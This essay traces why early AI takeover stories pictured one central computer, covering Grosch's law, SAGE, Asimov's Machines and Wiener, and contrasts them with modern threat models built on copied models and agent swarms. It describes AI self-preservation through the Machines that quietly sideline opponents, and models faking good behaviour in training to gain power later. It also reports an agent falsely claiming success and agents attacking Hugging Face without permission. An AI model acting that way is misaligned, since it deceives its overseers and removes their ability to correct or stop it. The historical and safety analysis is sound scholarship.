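# Why early takeover scenarios imagined one central supercomputer, and how modern threat models differ

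## Takeover scenarios and the two kinds of computing behind them

A takeover scenario describes how machines could gain power that people cannot take back. Novelists and scientists have written them since the early years of the electronic computer. In the 1950s and 1960s, they usually pictured one large computer in one place. In D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, for example, the title machine is a defence computer that its makers cannot switch off. Scenarios from the 2020s rarely feature a single machine and instead describe many copies of one AI model, agents spread over networks, or a slow handover of decisions without any seizure of power.

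The machines changed over the same sixty years. A powerful computer of the 1960s was a single object in a room that its owner could lock and guard, whereas a powerful AI model of 2026 is a file that its owner can run as thousands of copies at once. Without a rough idea of how each kind of machine works, it is hard to judge whether the early writers simply described the computers they knew or also saw something that holds for any hardware.

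### Takeover, loss of control and threat models

The word "takeover" suggests a coup, and much current writing uses it that way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems of very fast AI progress, describes AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests and which may therefore "wholly disempower the humans who are trying to control them". In the wider sense, a takeover scenario can involve either machines taking power or people giving it to them.

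Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems that matter. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes similar wording from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The words "that matter" exclude trivial cases, such as a chatbot that ignores a request, but not more serious ones, such as a system that ignores a request while running a power grid.

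There is no agreed definition of loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety group Apollo Research, compared the existing definitions and found disagreement on basic points. The EU code's definition includes cases where people could regain control. Under the 2025 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by an international group of experts, people have lost control only if there is "no clear path to regaining control". Some writers require a machine more intelligent than humans, whereas the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable" one. Chatbots behave contrary to their operators' instructions every day, and a bill by two US senators would count that as loss of control.

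Stix and colleagues propose a scale with three steps. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The scale seems to suit accidents better than takeovers, because it has no obvious place for a world in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, but have no say in anything. Stix and colleagues also set aside human disempowerment as too uncertain for their method. That leaves out gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as institutions stop needing them, without any seizure of power.

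A simpler division is more useful for comparing scenarios. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes active loss of control, in which AI systems evade or oppose human oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems because competitors do the same or because they trust the results. Delegation means handing decisions to machines because they decide faster, better or more cheaply. A single case can involve both active and passive loss of control. An army might delegate its air defence to a machine that reacts faster than any officer, and later find that the machine resists every attempt to take the job back.

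The term "threat model" comes from computer security and means a description of who could cause harm, how they would do it, and what would stop them. A bank's threat model for its vault includes a burglar, a drill and an alarm. A novelist can leave out the alarm, and many takeover scenarios leave out a comparable safeguard.

### A mainframe in the 1960s

Mainframes were the large, costly computers of the 1950s to 1970s. One machine, with its tape drives, card readers and printers, filled a room and needed its own cooling and staff. An organisation such as a bank, a university or an air force bought or rented it, and many people there shared it. Sharing made economic sense because bigger machines did each calculation for less money. According to a rule of thumb called Grosch's law, a computer's power grew as the square of its price.

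A programmer wrote instructions by hand on printed forms. A keypunch operator typed them onto cards, one line of up to 80 characters per card, and the programmer handed the deck to a machine operator, who loaded it along with other people's. The computer ran the jobs in turn. The printout might come back hours later, and one mistyped card could mean repeating the whole process. During the 1960s, time-sharing began to ease this routine by switching the computer among users at terminals so quickly that each seemed to have sole use of it. The users still shared one machine, so they all had to stop working when it went down.

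A program was also tied to the type of machine it was written for. IBM, which dominated the market, sold one line of computers for science and another for business, with completely different instruction sets. Machine code written for the scientific 7090 would not run on the commercial 7070. Languages such as FORTRAN made programs easier to move, and so did IBM's System/360 family from 1964, whose models largely shared one instruction set. But moving a big program to another maker's computer still took a team of programmers.

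*Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach's 1970 article for *Life* magazine, gives a sense of the scale of computers at the time. Shakey (its builders spelled the name with an "e") was a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California. On a typed command, it searched the rooms along a corridor for a platform with a block on it, pushed a ramp into place, drove up and nudged the block off. The computer that did most of the calculation stood in a nearby room and held about 7 million bits (single 0s or 1s). Darrach reported that the largest standard computer on the market could store about 36 million bits in a six-foot cube. That is 4.5 megabytes, or roughly one photograph from a present-day phone.

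Somebody also had to spell out nearly everything such a machine did. Darrach defined a program as a set of instructions for one problem, and a new problem meant a new program. Seymour Papert of MIT was then trying to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert told Darrach that it took a page of instructions to convey that "Mary had a little lamb" didn't mean she ate it for lunch.

### A current AI model

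Engineers write the training procedure for a current AI model, not the model itself. The procedure passes a huge quantity of text, images and other data through a network of simple calculating units and adjusts the strengths of the connections, a little at a time, until the output improves. Those strengths, called weights, are the numbers that make up the trained model, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

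Training compute is the calculation needed to make a model, and running compute is the calculation needed to use it afterwards. Mainframe users had no real counterpart to this split, because writing a program mostly took people's time and only running it took machine time.

Training a model produces a file of weights. For a model with 100 billion weights at 16 bits each, the file is 1.6 trillion bits, which would have filled about 44,000 of Darrach's six-foot cubes and now fits on a thumb drive. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. The chips don't have to be the ones that trained it, but an ordinary office computer can't run the largest models. Each running session is a copy, or instance, and thousands can run at once from the same weights.

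Some developers keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to the models, while others release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. It also warns that their risks spread "internationally and irreversibly once weights are released". Copying also makes rogue deployments possible, in which copies of a model run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. A mainframe owner hardly had to consider this possibility. A thief could start a rogue deployment, and in some threat models the AI system starts it itself.

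A model on its own only produces output. To make an agent, developers run the model in a loop with tools. The model produces a command, such as a web search or a change to a file, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model uses the result to produce the next command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* treats agents' ability to act directly on the systems they connect to as the important difference from earlier generative AI. A group of agents that share information and divide work is called a swarm.

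*Towards self-driving codebases* describes Lin's work building a system of coding agents to write a web browser at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. A single agent lost track of the plan and kept reporting success when the work was far from finished. Lin then tried a group of equals that coordinated through one shared file. They held on to the file too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents produced only as much as one to three would have. A hierarchy finally worked. A planner divided up the job and passed parts of it to subplanners, and workers did the programming, each on its own copy of the code. The workers had no information about the larger system and sent a written report up the hierarchy when they finished.

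This arrangement ran for a week without human intervention, made about 10 million tool calls and peaked at roughly 1,000 code changes an hour. Thousands of agents took part over the week, though most of Lin's runs peaked at several hundred agents at a time. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and called the results buggy and incomplete and the method expensive.

Developers run many copies mainly to save time. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, cites a research tool from the AI company Anthropic in which parallel work cut the time for complex queries by up to 90 percent. Swarms have since become an ordinary product. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a page in the manual for its Antigravity programming tool, describes a team of named agents that divide up a job, work on it simultaneously and post messages on a shared board, while another agent checks the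 results. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used a similar board without permission to exchange messages, and roughly 700 attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

### Five questions to put to every scenario

Every takeover scenario includes answers, if only by assumption, to five questions: where the system runs, how many instances of it exist, how it gains power, why people cannot take that power back, and what drives it. A scenario about a mainframe has a different starting point from one about a model.

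A mainframe runs in one place, while a modern AI model usually runs in several, including the developer's data centres, those of cloud companies that rent out chips, and perhaps a customer's own servers. If the model's weights are public, nobody can list all the places where it runs.

How many agents run is a separate question from where they run. Lin put each swarm on one large machine to avoid the trouble of spreading it over several, so hundreds of agents shared a single location, though GPT-5.2 itself presumably ran in a data centre elsewhere. The number of agents depends mainly on cost. A second mainframe cost about as much as the first, whereas a second copy of a model adds only the cost of the compute to run it. The value of the extra copies is disputed. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that more agents bring speed, but that the gains on harder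 problems shrink very quickly. The essay's introduction mentions a possible counterexample: many people credit a large swarm with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

A mainframe's power was limited to what people had connected to it, such as a printer, a payroll or a line from a radar station. An agent also begins with what people give it. Stix and colleagues separate its affordances, the opportunities its surroundings offer for affecting the world, from its permissions, what it has authority to do with them. An agent with a web browser, a company's bank login and permission to spend has plenty of both. It might get more by breaking into other systems, or because people find it useful. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the second route, in which AI systems start out writing emails and handling administrative work,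 AI-managed operations come to set the pace, and firms then need more AI to keep up. The same paper says of military AI that its power "does not stem from any outright seizure".

Whether people can take back power depends on the off switch, meaning any way to stop a system, from cutting its electricity to ending its runs. An operator could cut the electricity to a mainframe, so a scenario about one needs a reason why nobody does. The company that runs a model can end every session on its own servers, but not those that someone else has started from a stolen or published file. Even where the switch works, people may hesitate to use it because of the damage a shutdown would cause. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares AI infrastructure to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense losses.

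The two machines differ most on the last question, what drives the system. If a mainframe did something harmful, a programmer could in principle go through the cards and find the instruction responsible. A model's tendencies come from training, with its users' instructions added on top, so there is no single line to find. Lin's agents would follow instructions "to the end, good or bad", so the trouble there was mostly badly written orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers systems that have goals nobody gave them and fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the pressure can come from companies and armed forces that are afraid of falling behind, even if the machines have no goals of their own.

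## Why bigger computers were cheaper, and what planners concluded

In the 1960s, many well-informed people expected computing to be concentrated in a few very large machines. Their main reason was that big machines calculated so much more cheaply than small ones that it looked wasteful for every firm and government office to keep its own.

### Grosch's law

The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* quotes a 1953 paper by Herbert Grosch, who worked for IBM from 1945 to 1951. Grosch compared the cost of a multiplication on different machines. A multiplication on a desk calculator had once cost one cent and by then cost about four. A big electronic machine did a million an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent. Grosch proposed a general rule, "which I modestly call Grosch's law": to make a calculation ten times cheaper, a machine has to do it a hundred times as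 fast.

Most later writers put the rule as P = kC², where P is a computer's power in operations per second, C is its price and k depends on the technology of the year. The cost of one operation is proportional to C/P, which equals 1/(kC), so a more expensive machine is cheaper per operation. Because C is the square root of P/k, the cost per operation is also proportional to 1/√(kP), which means it falls as the square root of speed. An operation on a machine a hundred times as fast costs a tenth as much, which is how Grosch first put the rule.

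Suppose a small computer costs $100,000 and does one unit of work an hour. Four of them cost $400,000 and do four units an hour. Under Grosch's law, a single $400,000 computer does 4², or 16, units an hour, because it costs four times as much as one small machine. The buyer gets the full benefit only if there are 16 units of work to do each hour.

Grosch had little evidence for this. In a later Computerwoche column, *Grosch's Law Revisited*, he recalled plotting the line on scrap paper in 1949 or 1950, before factories made computers in quantity. The points included tables of logarithms, punched-card machines and ENIAC, the first large electronic computer in the United States. He called his cost figures for the one-off machines "the wildest kind of guesswork".

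### How well the law held

Kenneth Knight of Stanford's business school made the first large test. Knight published figures on 225 computers introduced between 1944 and 1963 in 1966, and a second set covering 1963 to 1967 in 1968. To compare machines of very different designs, Knight estimated how many standard operations each could do in a second. The mix of operations came from about 15 million instructions traced on two IBM machines for scientific work, and from nine business programs, such as payroll and billing, for commercial work. Knight found no good way to calculate the effect of memory, so he asked 43 engineers, programmers and other experts how much it mattered. He measured cost by rent, as the number of seconds of machine time a dollar would buy.

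From these figures Knight estimated the exponent in the law. An exponent of 2 matches Grosch's rule, an exponent of 1 means that size brings no saving, and an exponent above 2 means that big machines are an even better bargain than Grosch thought. For computers of the 1950s and early 1960s, Knight got 2.18 for commercial work and 1.92 for scientific work, both close to 2. The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) reanalysed the same figures with modern methods and got 2.38 for commercial work and 3.56 for scientific work, but could not explain the gap. The companion article adds that the machines of any single year don't fit the law closely.

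The law then broke down for computers introduced from 1963 to 1967, because the advantage of big machines had grown. Knight's exponents for these computers were 2.5 for scientific work and 3.1 for commercial work, and the reanalysis put both at about 2.9. With an exponent of 2.5, doubling the price multiplied the power by almost six, rather than the four Grosch's formula predicted. The economic case for large computers was therefore stronger than the formula implied when the best-known takeover stories, such as *Colossus* (1966), appeared.

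Two 1965 models in IBM's System/360 family illustrate the saving. By Knight's figures, the 360/75 cost about six times as much to rent as the 360/30 but did commercial work about 84 times as fast, so a dollar bought nearly 14 times as many operations on the larger machine. Knight warned against relying on the figures for any one computer, but they would have to be very wrong to close a gap that wide.

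The consultant Charles Adams, however, had declared Grosch's law repealed in 1962, because cheap and expensive computers by then used the same kind of fast memory. He half-seriously suggested replacing the law's square with a square root, then advised readers to forget the result because he did not intend to defend it.

Knight found a more important exception among the most powerful machines. The Univac LARC, the IBM Stretch and the computers of the SAGE air-defence system each set a record for power, but their price rose faster than their power. Knight concluded that the most powerful computer possible would not be the most economical. Price was therefore a good reason to build a large shared computer, but not to build a single machine far more powerful than any other in the world.

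All these tests also relied on the prices makers charged rather than what the machines cost to build. The computing executive Paul Strassmann objected in 1997 that it had never been clear whether Grosch's law reflected real costs or just IBM's pricing. He said IBM's sales staff used the law to persuade customers to take more capacity than they needed. Knight had raised the same suspicion about pricing in 1966, and Grosch partly conceded the point in the column, accepting that the law's use in pricing had made it something of "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Nobody is likely to settle the matter now because, as The Shape of Code notes, reliable data on the cost of designing and building those computers do not exist.

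The objection made little practical difference to a planner in 1966, because the customer had to pay IBM's price whatever the reason for it. It matters more to anyone who thought giant computers were inevitable, because a company can quickly change its prices.

By the 1980s, buyers could choose among mainframes, minicomputers (smaller machines that a laboratory or department could afford) and personal computers. *Grosch's law re-revisited* (Ein-Dor, 1985) found that the law still seemed to hold within each size group but not between groups. A large mainframe might still be better value than a small one, but not necessarily better value than a minicomputer. *Economies of scale in computing* (Mendelson, 1987) went further and found constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the money buys twice the computing. If so, hardware prices gave an organisation no reason to put all its work on one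 machine.

In *Grosch's Law* (1988), a letter to the journal that had published Mendelson's analysis, an economist objected that Mendelson had started from a model with constant returns, so finding them was hardly surprising. That is a fair worry about the statistics, but market trends were consistent with Mendelson's finding. According to *Bell's Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes*, the microprocessor, a whole processor on one chip, appeared in 1971 and then improved faster than the circuits inside mainframes. Computers that combined several microprocessors displaced minicomputers around 1990 and mainframes around 1995. Since then, the largest computers have been collections of small ones. Economies of scale have returned with modern data centres, but they come from bulk buying and shared fixed costs, not from a bigger processor.

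### The computer utility

A low cost per operation doesn't help a firm that has only a few hours of computing work a week. In the MIT doctoral thesis *Economies of Scale in Computer Use*, Selwyn (1970) began with the puzzle that the overwhelming majority of computers in service were fairly small, even though large ones were cheaper to use. Staff and other running costs didn't explain this, because including them made the advantage of large installations even greater.

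Selwyn used data on nearly 10,000 computers in manufacturing to infer the most efficient size from firms' choices. The firms seemed to behave as if size brought real savings, and Selwyn concluded that the ideal installation might be larger than any machine then on sale. This seems to conflict with Knight's finding about the record-breaking computers, but Selwyn studied what ordinary manufacturers chose, while Knight measured what power cost at the limit of the technology. Selwyn argued that so many machines were small because firms wanted control of their own computer and moving programs to another one was expensive.

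Firms without enough work to fill a large computer could share one. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", suggested in a 1961 speech at MIT that computing might one day become a public utility like the telephone system. Greenberger (1964) presented the idea in *The Computers of Tomorrow*, an article in The Atlantic, and thought that by 2000 an online computer service might be as common as the telephone. Douglas Parkhill's book *The Challenge of the Computer Utility* followed in 1966. The utility company would own the big machines, and customers would connect to them from terminals over telephone lines and pay for what they used, as they did for electricity.

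Project MAC, an MIT time-sharing system, was already a working example. It had some 400 users, a few of whom could type problems into the computer from home. Time magazine expected such systems to become "a sort of public utility of information". History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing* cites an estimate that 800 service bureaus sold computer time and services to other companies in 1966, with combined revenue of $650 million, growing at 40 percent a year.

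Manley Irwin, an economist at the Federal Communications Commission, wrote in 1966 that data centres would sell computing power to the general public within a decade. The management writer Peter Drucker predicted in 1967 that in 20 years a typical large company would be about as likely to own a computer as a steam-generating plant. InfoStory's *Peter Drucker on Managing Moron Computers and the Information Utility (1967)* (2016) reproduces the passage. General Electric, which sold time-sharing services, made a similar comparison with company-owned electric generators.

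Some economists wondered whether such an industry would end up with a single supplier. Selwyn traces the reasoning to John Stuart Mill, who observed in 1848 that London could get cheaper gas and water if competing companies didn't duplicate one another's pipes. Where costs keep falling with size, the largest firm can undercut the others until none remain, and the public then needs a regulator to protect it from monopoly prices. The Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into computers and communications in 1966, and people seriously debated whether to regulate computing as a utility.

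So the idea of one organisation supplying a whole country's computing also appeared outside novels. But that organisation could use many machines, just as an electricity company has many power stations. By 1966 IBM was running a nationwide system of time-sharing centres. The economists argued for regulation because they worried about prices, not because a computer might refuse its customers' instructions.

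Distance was one of the utility's main problems. According to History of Computer Communications, telephone charges made time-sharing unprofitable once a terminal was more than a hundred miles from the computer. A utility therefore needed many local centres, which gave up some of the savings from size. Customers also gained an alternative when 91 new companies introduced minicomputers between 1968 and 1972. Grosch dismissed minicomputers as "the methadone" for users who wanted to get off "the heroin of time-sharing", according to IEEE Computer Society's short biography, *Herbert Reuben John Grosch*. Drucker's 20 years ended in 1987, the year of Mendelson's paper, when large companies owned more computers than ever.

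### SAGE, the national data center and Glushkov's network

The best real model for a computer in command was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, and price had much less to do with it. The United States began operating SAGE in 1958 to defend North America against Soviet bombers. Radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines to a direction centre, which held two enormous IBM computers, one working and one on standby. The working computer combined the readings into a picture of the sky. Officers decided which aircraft were hostile and which weapons to use against them. The computer then calculated a course for the interceptor and could send steering commands by radio to its autopilot.

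People still decided whether to attack, as the word "semi-automatic" implies. But no officer had time to check the picture against the raw radar readings, so the decision depended on the machine's work throughout. A writer could easily have gone from SAGE to imagining a computer that also chose the targets.

SAGE had more than 20 direction centres, one of them in Canada, so it was not a model for the single central machine. Each centre was responsible for its own sector, exchanged data with its neighbours and could take over part of a neighbour's work. The spare computer in each building also helped keep the system running if a machine broke down. Even so, an enemy with nuclear missiles had only a few dozen buildings to target. In the early 1960s, Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, was designing communication networks with no central point, so that they could keep working after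 an attack.

The proposed national data center, by contrast, was civilian. In 1965, a committee of social scientists under the Yale economist Richard Ruggles recommended a federal center to preserve statistics scattered among government agencies and make them available for research. Economists could then combine data from different agencies. The plan made many journalists and members of Congress think of a file on every American in one government computer.

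A House subcommittee under Cornelius Gallagher held hearings on the plan in 1966. Critics such as the writer Vance Packard warned that a central store of personal records would give too much power to whoever controlled it. They feared that officials would use the computer to watch citizens, not that the computer would have purposes of its own. Baran also testified, and warned that rejecting the national data center might not be enough. If agencies and companies linked their own computers by telephone, the same records could be brought together without it. Congress never funded the center, but linked databases developed anyway.

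In the Soviet Union, Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, wanted to use computers to run the planned economy. Soviet planners had to match the output of thousands of factories with the needs of thousands of others, and they were struggling to keep up with the paperwork. From the early 1960s, Glushkov developed a plan, later known as OGAS, for a network with a main computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 centres in other large cities and as many as 20,000 local access points. Factories would report their stocks and output through the network, and planners would use the results to set targets.

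It was one of the most ambitious systems of machine-assisted government yet proposed, but it was designed as a network. Moscow would decide who had access, and authorised users in different cities could then contact each other without going through the main centre. Ministries didn't want to give up control of their own information, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed the full scheme. In 1970, the Soviet leadership approved only a reduced version, and the ministries built separate systems that often could not work together.

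Glushkov wanted a single network because a planned economy had one national plan, which seemed to need all the information brought together. The American data center similarly appealed to economists who were tired of incomplete statistics. In both cases, planners centralised information to get a complete view of the country, and the cheaper calculation described by Grosch's law was at most a welcome extra.

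### Price, command and the single antagonist

The price of computers explains why the machine in early takeover scenarios is huge, why a government or large organisation owns it, and why nobody has another at home. It doesn't explain why there is only one. On Knight's figures, a sensible buyer in 1966 would have chosen a large computer, but not the very largest. Even a monopoly computer utility would have had many centres, and thousands of firms would have kept their own machines for the reasons Selwyn gave.

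Military command offers a stronger reason to imagine a single computer, because even an army with many computers cannot have two supreme commanders giving contradictory orders. Missiles also shortened the time for a decision from hours to minutes, which was a reason to give more of the work to a machine. In 1966, the North American air-defence command moved its operations centre into tunnels under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, so it was not far-fetched that year to imagine a defence computer inside a mountain. Price mattered little to such customers. The US Air Force bought SAGE's computers even though they were among Knight's three clear exceptions to Grosch's law, because it needed their power whatever the cost per operation. But the armed forces also had the best reasons to avoid depending on one machine, and they didn't rely on just one for SAGE, so the single computer was a simplification.

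Fiction writers had their own reason to imagine a single machine. It can have a name and a voice, it can threaten and bargain, and the hero can try to reach the room where it stands. All of this is harder to write about two dozen direction centres exchanging radar tracks. E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* put all of humanity in the care of one worldwide Machine in 1909, decades before there were electronic computers or any price advantage to building bigger ones. In Fredric Brown's *Answer* (1954), engineers connect all the computers on billions of planets, and the resulting network speaks as a single character.

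A story doesn't need its antagonist to be a single character, though. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", a population of artificial workers rises against its makers. The needs of fiction alone therefore can't explain why so many writers of the 1960s chose a computer in a guarded room over an army of robots. Mainframes and military command centres probably explain that choice.

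Later films make it possible to separate the two influences. By 2003, the mainframe in its guarded room was no longer the standard image of a powerful computer. In *Terminator 3*, released that year, the defence system Skynet turns out to be software running on ordinary computers all over the world, with no central machine for the heroes to destroy, but it still has one name and one purpose.

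## Asimov's four Machines and Wiener's governing machine, 1948–1960

The French Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle imagined a computer that would run a whole state more than a decade before Glushkov planned his network for the Soviet economy. He described it in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, in a review of *Cybernetics*, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener's new book on control and communication in animals and machines. According to Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010), hardly any computers in the modern sense existed at the time, and France had none.

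### Dubarle's governing machine

Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints the review. Dubarle described American calculating machines that covered more than 100 square metres and could work out a shell's path in 30 seconds, less time than the shell took to land. A skilled person needed at least two days for the same calculation. He thought these machines probably mattered more than the atomic bomb. A later machine might collect information on production and markets, combine it with average human psychology, and calculate how a situation would probably develop. It might even take over all of a government's decisions. Dubarle called it a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine.

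Human affairs are uncertain, but Dubarle pointed out that anti-aircraft equipment already handled uncertainty by aiming at where a pilot would probably be. A chess machine, which seemed feasible, would show that a computer could also choose a good move. He then drew on game theory, in which the mathematician John von Neumann had analysed contests between players who each try to win. A state with a governing machine would be the best-informed player in every contest. Everyone else would have to cooperate with its plan or face almost immediate ruin, and the state wouldn't need violence to enforce this.

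Dubarle doubted that this would happen soon, because people change the rules of politics as they play and the Gallup poll had just got the 1948 presidential election wrong. He thought prediction could be stable only if most people were too ignorant to react to what was being done to them, or if they agreed to leave the decisions to a privileged few. In Wiener's translation, the result would be "a world worse than hell for every clear mind".

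In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book for general readers, Wiener (1950) quoted the review at length but disagreed about the danger. In the 1954 revision, he called the governing machine far too crude to take control of humanity on its own. He saw the real danger as a person or group using it "to increase their control over the rest of the human race". Critics of the American national data center had much the same worry in 1966.

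Wiener added that leaders could govern mechanically without such a machine. He thought both sides in the Cold War were already doing so by planning strategy with game theory. In his view, a sort of governing machine was already operating, made up of this technique and a "machine-like group of men" rather than a single computer.

The same chapter contains a hint of a different problem. Wiener distinguished between a machine's constraints, which its designer fixes permanently, and its preferences, which it can change as it learns. A learning chess machine whose designer didn't build in the rules of chess as constraints might "change without notice" into a machine that did something else entirely.

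### The Evitable Conflict

Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" came out in the same year as Wiener's book, first in a magazine and then as the last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950). In the story, by 2052 the world has four regions, each with a computer, called a Machine, that plans its economy. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed small errors: the steel industry has produced 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, a mercury mine in Spain is behind on production, and a food factory in Tientsin has laid off workers. The Machines aren't supposed to make mistakes, so Byerley asks Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, for help.

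The Machines have no police or soldiers. People follow their instructions, Byerley explains, "because it was the wisest course and men knew it", and doing so has ended war, unemployment and famine. The official in charge of the Eastern Region calls his job largely a sinecure, since the Machine does all the work. His counterpart in the Tropic Region considers the Machine a convenience and says his people could manage without it, only less well and more slowly. Managing without it would be harder in the East, which has 1.7 billion people to feed and has used its Machine to expand the yeast industry twentyfold in ten years.

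Waste in the East has grown from about 0.001% of production to just under 0.1%. The official reasonably blames the industry's growing complexity, but a deliberate error that small would be very hard to notice.

No one can check the Machines' calculations either. A team of mathematicians took several years to design an artificial brain for calculation, then used it to design a more complicated one, and so on. The Machines are the result of ten such steps, and the research director of the company that makes them admits that no human can inspect them for faults. When Byerley asked a Machine about the steel, his staff gave it the original data, its own answer and what had happened, and it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation."

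False data is also an unlikely cause, because a Machine rejects any figure that conflicts with its other information, such as an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa. Byerley concludes that people are disobeying the Machines. Several of those involved belong to the Society for Humanity, a small group of powerful men who oppose the Machines. Byerley wants to ban the Society and remove its members from responsible posts.

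Calvin tells him that disobedience can't explain the losses. When a manager departs from an instruction, the Machine uses the departure as data for the next one. For example, if the best output is 100 tons and the manager always adds a tenth, the Machine can set the target at 91 and the manager will produce the right amount. Calvin reasons that if the Machines can correct for disobedience, any losses that remain must be deliberate.

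The Machines' motive comes from the First Law of Robotics, which is built into all of Asimov's robots and forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Calvin thinks that the Machines, which work for everyone, apply the rule to humanity as a whole. Nothing would damage the economy as much as losing the Machines, so they have to protect themselves for humanity's sake. They do this by moving their opponents out of positions of influence, with as little harm to each as they can manage. A plant manager in the East loses his business to a more efficient competitor that his Machine never warned him about, and takes a lesser job. The canal's engineer resigns after a cave-in, and the mercury company is selling its mine.

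Calvin admits that this is a guess. The losses fit Byerley's theory too, because people who ignore good advice tend to do badly. The canal engineer's account supports Calvin, since he insisted that he had followed the Machine faithfully and that its answer had been different the first time. But he had an obvious reason to lie, and when officials ran his figures through the Machine again, they got only the second answer.

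Most people in the story don't know there is anything to resist. The few who oppose the Machines have each lost influence for what looks like an ordinary business reason, and Calvin predicts that Byerley's ban would fail as well. When he objects that humanity has lost its say in its own future, she answers that it never really had one, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces, the climate and war.

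Asimov's four Machines do not check one another. Each accepts the others' results as correct data, so an error in one affects all four. They also have the same First Law, and the same rule applied to the same data would lead each Machine to the same conclusion about the Society. They could therefore act as one against an opponent without exchanging secret messages, and Asimov describes none.

### Multivac

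In a loose series of later stories, Asimov did use a single vast computer, called Multivac. The name echoed UNIVAC, a real computer that became famous on election night in 1952 for forecasting Eisenhower's landslide from early returns. In 1948, Dubarle had used a failed election forecast as evidence that a governing machine was a long way off. In Asimov's "Franchise" (1955), Multivac works out the result of a presidential election by questioning one voter.

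Of Asimov's Multivac stories, "All the Troubles of the World" (1958) comes closest to the Machines. Multivac has spread through Washington and its suburbs, with connections to every town on Earth, and it runs the economy and predicts crimes. It also manipulates people, but for the opposite purpose. Tired of carrying humanity's troubles, it secretly guides a boy towards destroying it. The plot requires a central computer that a single visitor can wreck, so it would not work with the four Machines, which have no central site.

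"The Machine That Won the War" (1961) reverses the idea. People are in charge throughout, but the computer's reputation hides this. Everyone credits Multivac with a military victory, but the three men who ran the war confess to one another that they didn't trust it. One had altered the data, another had altered the results, and the third had made the big decisions by tossing a coin.

### Wiener's warning in *Science*

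By the end of the 1950s, Wiener no longer thought machines were too crude to be dangerous in themselves. He explained why in a December 1959 lecture, published as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). His main evidence was a program that played checkers on an IBM computer. A simple game-playing program scores each possible move by adding up features such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, each multiplied by a fixed weight. A learning program also reviews its past games and adjusts the weights to best separate wins from losses. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the checkers program could beat its programmer, although it was still clumsy at finishing games.

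Wiener gave two warnings about machines like this. One was that a machine might work so fast that people could understand what it did only long after it had finished. He compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but don't send back enough information about their position for the patient to stand. Similarly, the operators of a fast machine might have a working off switch but not know until too late that they should use it.

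Wiener also warned that a machine would pursue the goal people had given it, which might not be the one they meant. He recalled "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner by making far more bottles than anyone would buy. Wiener expected armed forces to use learning machines to decide when to launch their weapons. Such a machine couldn't learn from real nuclear wars, so it would have to practise on war games. If the rules of the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points.

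Speed and a wrong goal are each much less serious alone, because people can stop a slow machine and don't need to stop one that has the right goal. The bottle factory is therefore a rather weak example, since it runs for six months before the owner notices a problem he could have found by looking in the warehouse. The war machine is a better example. Wiener concludes that if people can't interrupt a machine in time, they need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, treats this as an early statement of the problem of aligning AI with human preferences.

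### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had lost to the checkers program, disputed Wiener's account of it. He published what he called a refutation in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, a machine puts out only what someone has put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he wrote, are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer has specified.

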